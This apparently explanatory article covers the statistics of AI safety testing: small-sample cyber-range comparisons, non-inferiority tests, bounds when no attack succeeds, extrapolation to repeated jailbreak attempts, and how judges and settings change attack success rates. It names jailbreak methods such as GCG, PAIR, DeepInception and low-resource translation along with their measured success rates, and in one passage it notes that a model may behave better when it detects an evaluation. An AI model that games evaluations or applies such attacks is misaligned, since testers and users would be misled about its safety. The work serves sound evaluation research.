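Some tests are so expensive that testers make only ten attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", on which a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. The agent can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber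 capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model.

The rate doubled, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.37. If the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, a gap at least as large as six to three would appear more than a third of the time. Newcombe's 95% interval for the improvement, which combines the two Wilson intervals, runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 60.

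If the true rates were 30% and 60%, Fisher's test with ten attempts per checkpoint would have only about 12% power to detect the doubling. The formula at the start of this section gives a requirement of 40 attempts per checkpoint, and Fisher's test requires somewhat more. All the attempts were on one network, so even a thousand more on that network would not show whether the newer checkpoint is better at attacking others.

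AISI had other reasons to say that the newer checkpoint produced stronger results. The newer checkpoint also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never completed it. If the earlier version also had ten attempts at that network, the p-value for this gap is 0.21, so this is weak evidence too, though it points the same way. Counting completed steps gets more information from each attempt than recording only whether the agent finished, because it also shows how far unfinished attempts got. In the April test, the earlier Mythos checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

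OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier Mythos checkpoint. The 95% interval for the difference in their success rates extends from 36 percentage points in one model's favour to 36 in the other's, so identical scores in a test this small are very weak evidence that two models are equally capable.

### Showing that a model is no less safe

A developer that has updated a model usually wants to show that safety hasn't got worse. This calls for a non-inferiority test, in which the tester chooses a margin (the largest worsening that would not matter in practice) and checks whether the data rule out anything larger. For attack success rates, the tester subtracts the old model's rate from the new one's and checks that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference is below the margin. A non-significant difference is not enough, because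 a test with too few prompts will produce one whether or not the models differ.

Non-inferiority testing comes from medicine, where a cheaper or gentler treatment may be worth using if it is nearly as good. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes the CAP-IT trial, which tested lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic in children with pneumonia. The researchers set a margin of 8 percentage points. The difference in poor outcomes was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9. The whole interval was below the margin, so the trial showed non-inferiority.

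Suppose a tester runs 100 prompts on a model before and after an update, and allows a margin of 5 points. Five prompts break only the old version and five break only the new one. The measured difference is zero and McNemar's p-value is 1, as clean a "no significant difference" as a test can give. But the standard error is √(0.10/100), or 3.2 points, and the interval runs from −6.2 to 6.2. A worsening of 6 points is still compatible with the data, so the update fails the non-inferiority test. If the true difference is zero and 10% of prompts are discordant, 80% power takes

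$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 0.10}{0.05^2} \approx 314$$

shared prompts. Halving the margin multiplies this by four, and a margin of 1 point would take about 7,850.

The margin therefore largely determines what a small test can show, and a tester who picks it after seeing the results can make almost any model pass. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) requires the tester to fix the margin in advance and recommends a smaller one where a wrong action would have serious consequences. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises basing it on a practical requirement or a known level of noise rather than a round number. In safety tests, the margin also has to suit the old model's failure rate. A margin of five percentage points may be tolerable when the old model fails on 40% of prompts, but when it fails on 1%, the same margin would let the rate rise to 6%.

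*Stateful CARS* (2026) sets a margin properly but has too little data. It compares AI agents on 15 tasks, with a margin of 0.10 on their average reward. Four of six variants failed the non-inferiority test only because their intervals were wider than the margin, which the paper treats as a lack of power, not as evidence of harm. Two variants of the same setup gave differences of −0.133 and +0.133.

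An equivalence test is stricter because the whole interval must be within the margin on both sides. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) explains that a 90% interval is enough if each of the two one-sided tests has a 5% error rate. Developers rarely need to show equivalence after a safety update, since a drop in attack success is not a problem. An equivalence test suits a claim that one model can substitute for another.

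*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) checked 16 such claims about compressed models, which store their parameters less precisely to save memory, and found that none came with a margin set in advance. It also compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their scores differed by only 0.58 points, but 9.1% of the answers were right in the first version and wrong in the second, and 8.5% were wrong in the first and right in the second. Two models with the same attack success rate can also fail on different prompts, which matters to a developer who is replacing a model and has built extra defences around the old one's known weaknesses.

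Showing equivalence within 2 points with 80% power at this level of disagreement would take about 3,780 problems. Singh calculates 2,730 for the same power, but that number gives each of the two one-sided tests an 80% chance of passing. When the versions really are equal, both tests pass only about 60% of the time.

### A published claim on public prompts

In 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that o1, a model trained to reason about safety rules before it answers, complied with fewer harmful requests than existing models and refused fewer harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues applied significance tests to this prominent claim, comparing o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the two public prompt sets in Guan and colleagues' main comparison. They estimated the counts by measuring pixels in a published chart.

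| Prompt set | o1 correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet correct | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (313 harmful prompts) | 274 | 247 | 0.004 |
| XSTest (250 harmless prompts that look harmful) | 232 | 222 | 0.12 |

The claim holds only if both differences are real, and the one on XSTest isn't significant. Beyer and colleagues conclude that the public results alone would not support the claim, but that the paper's findings remain sound because OpenAI also tested the models on larger internal sets. At these rates, with a separate sample of prompts for each model, reaching 80% power on harmless prompts would take about 816 prompts per model, more than three times the size of XSTest.

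Their tests treat the two models' results as separate samples, even though both models answered the same prompts. On XSTest, o1 wrongly refused 18 prompts and Claude wrongly refused 28. Under the exact McNemar test for paired results, this difference would be significant only if both models refused at least 13 of the same prompts. The chart doesn't show how many they had in common, so readers can't tell whether the difference is significant.

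A non-inferiority test would only need to show that o1 was not worse than the other model by more than a margin set in advance. The 95% interval for o1's advantage on XSTest runs from −1 to 9 points, so o1 would have passed with a margin of 2 points, but no margin was set beforehand. Together with the StrongREJECT result, a pass would support the more modest claim that o1 complied with fewer harmful requests and was at most slightly worse on harmless ones.

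Even this claim depends on the judge. The StrongREJECT counts come from an automated judge. The OpenAI paper also reports human verification, in which o1 resisted 92% of the attacks and Claude 90%. With 313 prompts, Beyer and colleagues calculate a p-value of 0.38 for that difference.

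## What does it show when no attack succeeds?

Suppose a tester runs 50 prompts and every attack fails. The measured attack success rate is 0%, where the normal interval is useless. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be before a clean result became surprising. If attacks succeed on each prompt independently with probability *p*, the attacker fails on all *n* prompts with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound:

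$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 50 prompts the bound is 5.8%. At any higher true rate, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications, for samples of more than 30 patients.

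| Prompts, all without success | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% |

Some papers report a higher bound for the same data because they use a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves only 2.5% in each tail. For 100 prompts, this raises the bound from 3.0% to 3.6%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, reports an exact bound of 3.6% for a cell with no successes, where the bootstrap interval ran from zero to zero.

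The bound applies to the average over the prompts tested, and attacks can succeed much more often on a subgroup. If attacks failed on all 264 prompts in a test laid out like the MLCommons benchmark, with 24 prompts for each of eleven hazards, the bound would be 1.1% for the whole set but 11.7% for any single hazard.

These bounds are also poor inputs for further calculations. Someone who entered 11.7% for every hazard would expect 31 successes in 264 prompts, although the test found none. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can mislead like this, and recommends a Bayesian analysis with a prior based on what is already known. Priors meant to be neutral can give different bounds when there are no successes. After 50 prompts with no successes, the 95% upper bound is 5.7% if all rates were equally likely beforehand, but under 4% with the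 common Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1. An informative prior could draw on tests of earlier models, though a developer with a model to release has an incentive to choose a favourable one.

### How far a clean result should move belief

Kaur's power calculations showed that public prompt sets are too small to compare two models with low harm rates, but Kaur is more positive about what they can show for one model. The analysis starts with two hypotheses, that the model's harm rate is unacceptably high, say 0.1%, or that it is an acceptable 0.05%.

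With 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, the probability that no attack succeeds is 0.999⁵²⁰ = 59.4% under the first hypothesis and 0.9995⁵²⁰ = 77.1% under the second. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.594/0.771 = 0.77. Under Bayes' rule, the prior odds that the rate is too high are multiplied by this ratio, so a reader who thought the two hypotheses equally likely would lower their probability that the rate is too high from 50% to 44%.

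| Unacceptable rate | Clean result at that rate | Clean result at half that rate | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the rate is unacceptable, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 0.97 | 49% |

A clean result is weaker evidence of safety when the harm is rarer, because a model that sometimes produces the harm is more likely to pass the test. At a rate of 1%, a tester should expect about five harmful responses in 520 prompts, so finding none is informative. At 0.01%, the expected number is 0.05, so the tester would probably find none whether or not the model ever produces the harm.

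The 59.4% is also the chance that a model with a harm rate of 0.1% passes all 520 prompts. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, close to the 3,000 that the rule of three gives when solved for the number of prompts. For a model with a harm rate of 1%, it takes 299. A model with the 0.1% rate would have a 12% chance of passing all 2,100 SafetyBench questions.

A single success can be weak evidence for the higher of two candidate success rates, and can even favour the lower one. If the candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, one harmful response in 520 prompts favours the lower rate by a factor of about seven, since either rate would normally produce more than one. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result favours the higher rate by a factor of 1.5. A success that the tester can reproduce does show that the model can produce the harmful output.

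The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds that a model is unsafe and regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay. This regulator needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less, which takes 915 clean prompts if the unacceptable rate is 1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. With a limit of 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds once the unacceptable rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur does not claim that any particular hazard is that rare, but says the case for safety would have to rest on other evidence if one were.

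### What the calculation assumes

All these numbers hold only if the trials are approximately independent. Suppose AdvBench's 520 prompts were 52 families of ten, with an intraclass correlation of 0.1 within each family. In a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary from family to family, the upper bound when no attack succeeds would rise from 0.57% to about 0.8%.

The tester also has to commit to a scoring rule for the calculation. A judge that counts borderline responses as harmful raises the measured harm rate, and may make an event that was too rare to test for detectable with a few hundred prompts. This is useful only if the tester cares about the borderline responses.

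When no attack succeeds, the result also provides no evidence about prompts unlike those tested. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came mostly from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks. Kaur also acknowledges that there are few published estimates of harm rates.

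For a tester with a small budget, a procedure that separates risky models from acceptable ones helps more than a longer list of prompts. Suppose a red-teaming campaign, in which experts adapt their attacks as they go, would break an unacceptably risky model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.90, or one ninth. A fixed prompt set would need about 4,400 prompts with no successful attack to match this, if attacks succeed at a rate of 0.1% against a risky model and 0.05% against an acceptable one. If the campaign would instead break acceptable models 85% of the time, its failure gives a ratio of 0.10/0.15, or two thirds, which is much weaker evidence that the model is acceptable.

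Kaur made up these campaign rates as an illustration, and real ones are hard to obtain. Measuring the 90% requires a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, and measuring the 10% requires models known to be acceptable. If the model under test behaves better when it detects an evaluation, results from the reference model will overstate how well the campaign distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones. The campaign also counts as one trial, however many messages the experts send, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones.

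### When the attacker can try again

When a test makes one attempt per prompt and none succeeds, it doesn't show whether repeated attempts would. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. If a model had that 1% chance on every prompt, a test of 50 prompts with one attempt each would find no successes about 60% of the time, yet an attacker with 90 attempts per prompt would succeed on about 60% of the prompts.

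Nguyen and colleagues observed such a jump in practice. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B without any attack, and none succeeded under any of their three judges. When they sampled 100 responses to each request, a language-model judge that followed the StrongREJECT scoring instructions recorded success on 50% of the requests, and a keyword judge on 100%.

Some of that increase may come from the judge's errors. The responses included incoherent and unrelated text, and every extra response is another chance for the judge to be wrong. A judge that mistakes 1% of refusals for successes would record at least one success on 63% of prompts after 100 attempts each, even if the model had refused every time.

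Predicting the effect of retries requires knowing how the chance of success per attempt varies across prompts, not just the average. An average of 1% could mean that every prompt has a 1% chance, in which case 90 attempts on each will break about 60% of them. It could also mean that attacks always succeed on one prompt in a hundred and never on the rest, in which case 90 attempts on each will still break only 1%.

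### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates this distribution with a method called SABER. The tester makes *n* attempts on each prompt, typically 100, and counts the successes. SABER then fits a Beta distribution to the prompts' chances of success. A Beta distribution is a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The fit allows for noise in each count, so a prompt with no successes in 100 attempts can still have a chance of success above zero.

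A prompt with chance θ resists *N* attempts with probability (1 − θ)^*N*. Averaging this over the Beta distribution shows that, for large *N*, the share of prompts still unbroken is roughly proportional to *N*^(−α). Write ASR@*N* for the share of prompts with at least one success in *N* attempts. SABER's most accurate version starts from the measured ASR@*n* and extrapolates:

$$1-\text{ASR@}N \approx (1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

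The fitted α was 0.37 under one judge for an attack on GPT-4.1-mini that randomly scrambles and capitalises letters. At that rate, each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the share of prompts still unbroken to 43% of its previous value. If 25% of prompts were still unbroken after 100 attempts, about 11% should be after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 HarmBench prompts, with three attacks, two models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts per prompt to establish the true ASR@1000, then predicted it from random samples of 100 attempts. The average error over the twelve combinations was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each prompt's observed success rate as its true chance, had an average error of 12.04 points. It goes wrong when no attempt succeeds, because it then estimates the prompt's chance as zero. A prompt with a 0.5% chance of success per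 attempt has a 61% probability of producing no successes in 100 attempts, but will almost certainly produce at least one in 1,000.

The "100 samples" in descriptions of SABER are attempts per prompt, so each combination took 15,900 attempts across 159 prompts. This is a tenth of the number needed to measure ASR@1000 directly, but over three times the 4,800 runs that the reduced designs in the budget example used across all their cells. Cutting the prompts to 40 increased the average error from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

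### When the extrapolation fails

A tester who has seen no successes can't use SABER, because α can't be estimated without them. SABER also works poorly when some prompts are truly unbreakable. Its Beta distribution gives every prompt some chance of success, so the predicted ASR@*N* approaches 100% as *N* grows. Feng and colleagues describe an extension that adds a group of prompts with zero chance. *Depth, Not Breadth* needed this extension because many of its prompts never succeeded in 100 attempts. But 100 failures on one prompt are compatible with any chance of success per attempt up to 3%, so the estimated size of the unbreakable group depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

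The Beta distribution passed the goodness-of-fit tests in nine of the twelve combinations. The largest error, 6 points, came in a combination with a marginal fit, where SABER predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. The prediction was too low in nine of the twelve combinations, which is the more dangerous direction for a safety test. One possible explanation comes from Biroli's *Escaping Alignment* (2026), which models the exponent that SABER holds fixed as slowly increasing with the number of attempts. A curve fitted at 100 attempts would then overestimate how many prompts survive 1,000. Biroli also argues that a small prompt set can distort the curve at very large attempt counts, because only a few hard prompts remain by then and the curve reflects those prompts more than any general law.

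Feng and colleagues used a single benchmark and no frontier models. Their formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't cover attacks that are adapted after earlier refusals. They also measured accuracy against the same judge's verdicts over more attempts, so an accurate prediction can still include the judge's false positives.

### Three samples or a hundred

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared shallow and repeated sampling on the same 90 prompts. With three responses per prompt at temperature zero, Google's Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 for safety and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. With 100 responses per prompt, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing can hide large differences between models.

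More samples alone can't explain this gap, because three responses per prompt and 100 responses per prompt estimate the same average failure rate. The scoring explains part of it, because the safety score gives half a point to a response that avoids the request without clearly refusing, while the failure rate counts it as a full failure. Applying Broadwater's scoring table to the 100-response results gives safety scores of about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. These are still below the shallow scores by four to six times the standard error that 270 independent responses would have. Something else probably differed between the two phases, such as how the judge applied the scale.

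The failure rates depend on what counts as a failure. If only harmful responses count, the rates fall to 5.4% for Gemma and 1.3% for GPT-OSS. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish. Broadwater converts the rates under the broader definition into about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma and 7,800 for GPT-OSS, but these figures hold only if users' queries resemble the 90 test prompts, which came from categories such as fraud and weapons.

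Repeated sampling catches prompts that fail only occasionally. In Broadwater's tests, the share of prompts with no observed failures fell for all four models as each prompt was sampled more times. Broadwater found that failure rates stabilized after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt, and estimated that testing 225 prompts would cost $0.95 per model with 50 samples per prompt, compared with $0.06 with three.

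## When can success rates from different prompt sets or studies be compared?

Two testers can measure different things and call both results the attack success rate (ASR). The difference between their numbers may then have nothing to do with which model is safer or which attack is stronger. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published ASR comparisons have this problem.

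### What a success rate estimates

In their account, a measured success rate estimates a probability that depends on three choices. The success criterion defines which responses count as harmful. The distribution of goals sets which harmful requests the tester wants to learn about, and in what proportions. The attack conditions cover everything else, including the attacker's access to the model, the model's settings and the resources available. The tester also needs a rule for turning several attempts on one prompt into a single result. Changing any of these means estimating a different probability.

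For a fair comparison, the two estimands have to be worth comparing, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. The measured rates also have to estimate them without systematic error, which is measurement validity. The prompts should therefore represent the intended goals, and the judge's verdicts should follow the intended criterion.

Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the first requirement with a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Nobody would accept a higher rate as evidence for the new treatment, and recruiting more patients would not help. The arithmetic is the same for prompts. If a test has a systematic error, or bias, of *b*, its typical total error is

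$$\sqrt{b^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and only the second term shrinks as *n* grows. With a bias of 10 percentage points and a measured rate near 30%, the typical error is 11.0 points with 100 prompts and 10.0 points with 10,000. Meanwhile the 95% interval narrows from about 9 points on either side to 0.9, so the larger test gives a wrong answer with much more apparent certainty.

### One attempt against many

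In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their attack, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of prompts against Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues traced how each rate was produced. Generation Exploitation leaves the prompt unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. For each prompt, Huang and colleagues collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model selected the most promising of the 392 for the judge to assess. GCG had one response per prompt, generated with the final version of its attack string.

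A prompt with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. A large gap in success rates could therefore appear even if GCG were the stronger attack on any single attempt. For a closer match, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest counting GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its 500 search steps works.

They then repeated the experiment with the same 100 prompts but collected 49 responses to each prompt under every setting, which let them separate the effect of the settings from that of the extra attempts. With one response per prompt, the success rate for Llama 2 13B Chat stayed around 20% under nearly all settings and changed only at the highest temperatures. When a prompt counted as broken if any of its 49 responses succeeded, the rate rose with temperature.

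The average success rate per attempt can stay the same while the chance of at least one success in repeated attempts changes, because the effect of extra attempts depends on how the chance of success varies across prompts. As the temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while more went from almost no chance of success to a small one. A prompt with a 2% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts.

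An elaborate attack can also look better than it is when it gets more attempts than the baseline. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, each with about 50 attempts per prompt, against a baseline of plain requests with one attempt each. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline scored 31%, the best method 88%, and most of the others less than 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent the same 160 plain requests to that model 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of them. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable, but much of the methods' advantage over the baseline may have come from the extra attempts.

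### Two subsets of unequal difficulty

Testers can match the number of attempts exactly and still get misleading results from different prompts. Suppose two models are identical, and attacks succeed against each of them on 5% of simple prompts and 40% of complex ones. To save money, one tester runs a subset that is 75% simple on the first model, and another runs a subset that is 25% simple on the second. The expected rates are

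$$0.75 \times 5\% + 0.25 \times 40\% = 13.75\%,$$

$$0.25 \times 5\% + 0.75 \times 40\% = 31.25\%.$$

The second model appears more than twice as vulnerable as the first. With 100 prompts per model, the difference would be significant in a standard test nearly nine times in ten, and with 400, almost every time. The mismatch can also make a safer model look worse. If the second model's success rates were half the first's on both kinds of prompt, at 2.5% and 20%, its overall rate on its harder subset would still be 15.6%, slightly higher than the first model's.

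If the testers recorded the type of each prompt, they can repair the comparison by reweighting. They calculate the rate separately for each type and combine the rates in a common mix:

$$\hat p_{\text{common}} = \sum_h w_h\,\hat p_h,$$

where *p̂_h* is the measured rate on type *h* and *w_h* is that type's share of the common mix. With half simple and half complex prompts, both models come out at 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%.

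Reweighting makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because a few prompts may have to carry a lot of weight. In a test of 100 prompts, the first model's 25 complex prompts determine half of its reweighted rate. That rate has a standard error of 5.1 points, compared with 3.8 for a test with 50 prompts of each type. About 56 prompts, split evenly between the two types, would have given the same precision.

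Reweighting also can't correct for a missing type of prompt. If the first subset had contained no complex prompts, we couldn't estimate how the first model handles them. And reweighting corrects only for differences that the labels capture. If the complex prompts in one subset are harder than those in the other, the reweighted rates will still be biased.

The choice of mix can also change which model looks safer. Suppose a third model has rates of 10% on simple prompts and 30% on complex ones. In an even mix, it scores 20% and looks safer than the first model, which scores 22.5%. If 90% of the prompts are simple, it scores 12% and looks less safe than the first model, which scores 8.5%. The order changes when two thirds of the prompts are simple, so a tester should fix the mix before seeing the results, preferably using evidence about the requests the model will receive.

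Running the same prompts on every model avoids most of these problems. Both models in a comparison then face the same difficulty, so nobody has to classify the prompts or guess how hard they are, and the tester can use a paired test. When separate groups want to keep their own selections, they can agree on a shared core and run it on every model. The core has to be large enough to support the comparison alone. If the two identical models above answer independently, the standard error of the difference in their success rates is 8.5 points with a balanced core of 40 prompts and 5.4 points when all 100 are shared. A published core also stops being a fair test if a developer trains a model on it, a danger Chouldechova and colleagues raise for fixed benchmarks in general.

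If the models cannot all be tested on the same prompts, each should at least get a random selection from one pool. If half the prompts in the pool are simple, the share of simple prompts in a random sample of 100 typically varies by about 5 points. That variation changes the success rate in this example by less than 2 points, and the ordinary standard error already accounts for it.

Comparisons between kinds of hazard have the same weakness even within one study. If every model gets the same ten prompts about fraud and the same ten about politics, the models can be compared on each topic. But a higher success rate on politics doesn't show that the models are more vulnerable there, because the political prompts may be easier. In Chu and colleagues' study, attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often on political activities, at over 80%. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts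 in that category against OpenAI's usage policy. Complying with one would clearly violate the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

### The same attacks under three judges

The choice of judge can completely change how attacks rank. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks with the same 50 AdvBench prompts on each of three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), giving 150 cases per attack. They scored the results in three ways. A keyword rule counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A classifier trained on human preferences between responses gave each response a risk score, and scores above 0.5 counted as successes. Finally, the language model Qwen3-30B followed the StrongREJECT instructions, which give refusals a zero and score other responses on how specific and convincing they are.

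| Attack | Responses considered per prompt | Keyword rule | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive rewording (PAP) | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 1 | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Genetic search (AutoDAN) | 1 | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| GCG | 1 | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Rewriting by the target model | 5 | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| PAIR | 3 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
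| Harmful examples in the prompt | 1 | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| Translation into low-resource languages | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |

Translation into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani ranks first under the keyword rule and the classifier, but last under Qwen3-30B. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna responses that the classifier's selection step had picked and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses contain no refusal phrase, but they don't help with the request.

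The classifier recorded no successes for DeepInception, where Qwen3-30B recorded 56 in 150, so it isn't simply a stricter version of the keyword rule. Qwen3-30B isn't a proven standard either, since Nguyen and colleagues did not check its verdicts against independent human labels. It also wrote the PAP prompts and guided the PAIR search, so it was judging some attacks it had helped create. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim statistical significance, but chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between 144 successes and 4 on the same 150 cases.

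The ranking of the models was much more stable. Averaged over the eight attacks, success rates were highest on Vicuna under every judge, followed by Qwen3 and then Llama 2. A reader could be fairly confident that the attacks worked best on Vicuna, but could not tell which attack was strongest.

Even a single judge can mislead if it makes different mistakes on different models. Let α be the true success rate, TPR (true positive rate) the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR (false positive rate) the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

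$$\text{ASR} = \text{TPR}\times\alpha + \text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha).$$

In one example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge labels about 80% of each model's responses correctly. On the first model, the judge counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it counts 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. With about 196 prompts per model, a test would have 80% power to detect this difference, even though the true success rates are the same.

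A tester who knows the error rates can reverse the calculation:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

This correction gives 50% for both models. People have to label a sample of each model's responses to estimate the error rates, and the correction makes the estimates of success rates less precise. Here it divides by 0.6, so matching the precision of a perfect judge would take 2.8 times as many prompts, even if the error rates were known exactly.

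Beyer and colleagues looked for such differences across many combinations of attacks and models, using two common judges, from HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The StrongREJECT judge consistently reported lower success rates, as expected from its stricter definition. The gap between the judges varied widely, reaching 25 points for some attacks and 24 for some models, so the choice of judge could change the rankings. Without human labels, they could not tell which judge was more accurate.

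The same judge can also give inconsistent verdicts. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) report in their abstract that the ASR can fall by up to 30 points when an attack has to succeed repeatedly to count. In their detailed results, requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points in 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. PAIR's ASR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%.

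Setting the judge's temperature to zero eliminated the drop, so the judge's randomness caused it, rather than unreliable attacks. If a judge calls a borderline response harmful 90% of the time, that response has only a 35% chance of ten harmful verdicts in a row. If one harmful verdict in ten were enough, it would almost always count as harmful.

The order of the attacks stayed the same under the stricter rule, so a mismatch of this kind may distort comparisons between papers more than comparisons within one paper. However, the evidence is weak because Monteuuis and colleagues give the number of prompts as 10 in one place and 1,000 in another. If they used 10 prompts with five runs each, the confidence intervals they calculated for 5,000 runs are far too narrow.

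### Settings that change the result

Nguyen and colleagues also reversed a ranking with the same judge by changing how many attempts each method got. In their main test on Vicuna, rewriting succeeded on 64% of prompts with five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception succeeded on 32% with a single response. When they gave DeepInception five responses and cut rewriting to one search of up to five rounds, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%.

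They decline to claim that repeated runs would show the same reversal, but the counts are hard to attribute to chance. Both attacks used the same 50 prompts, so McNemar's test applies. The overlap between their successes is unknown, but even the least favourable overlap gives a p-value of about 3% for the first ranking and well under 1% for the second. The cause of the reversal is less clear. Cutting rewriting to one search reduced the number of responses, but it also left the attack with one starting point instead of five. The experiment can't separate these effects, and giving both attacks the same limit on responses doesn't make their total computation equal.

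Much smaller details can also matter. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 100 HarmBench prompts and varied only the implementation, including the chat template (the fixed text and formatting around a user's message) and the token filter (which rejects attack strings that a user could not type).

| Chat template | Token filter | Number format | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face default | Strict | 16-bit | 85% |
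| Meta | Standard GCG code | 16-bit | 78% |
| Meta | Strict | 16-bit | 77% |
| Meta | Non-ASCII characters allowed | 16-bit | 73% |
| Meta | Strict | 8-bit | 71% |
| No system prompt | Strict | 16-bit | 47% |

Beyer and colleagues describe all six as setups that a researcher might use in good faith. Success rates for the five with a system prompt range from 71% to 85%, and removing the system prompt lowers the rate to 47%. Some of the 14-point range could be noise. If five identical setups were each tested on a separate sample of 100 prompts, their results would typically span about 10 points. These setups share the same prompts, which reduces that noise, but GCG's search is random and the table has no repeated runs. The drop to 47% is much too large to be noise.

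In a second experiment, on Llama-2-7B, the difference came from whether the code accounted for an invisible space that the model places at the start of its answers. GCG succeeded on 91% of 100 prompts when it did and on 63% when it did not. Two papers could therefore test GCG on the same model and prompts and report success rates 28 points apart without mentioning the cause.

Matching the attack conditions also requires choosing what to hold equal, such as the number of steps or the amount of computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the computation that each attack used on 200 HarmBench prompts. Against the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model before its alignment training, GCG, PAIR and a set of fixed templates all reached a 100% success rate within ten steps. But to succeed on half of the prompts, GCG needed an average of 59 trillion arithmetic operations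 per prompt, compared with 11 trillion for PAIR and 9 trillion for the templates.

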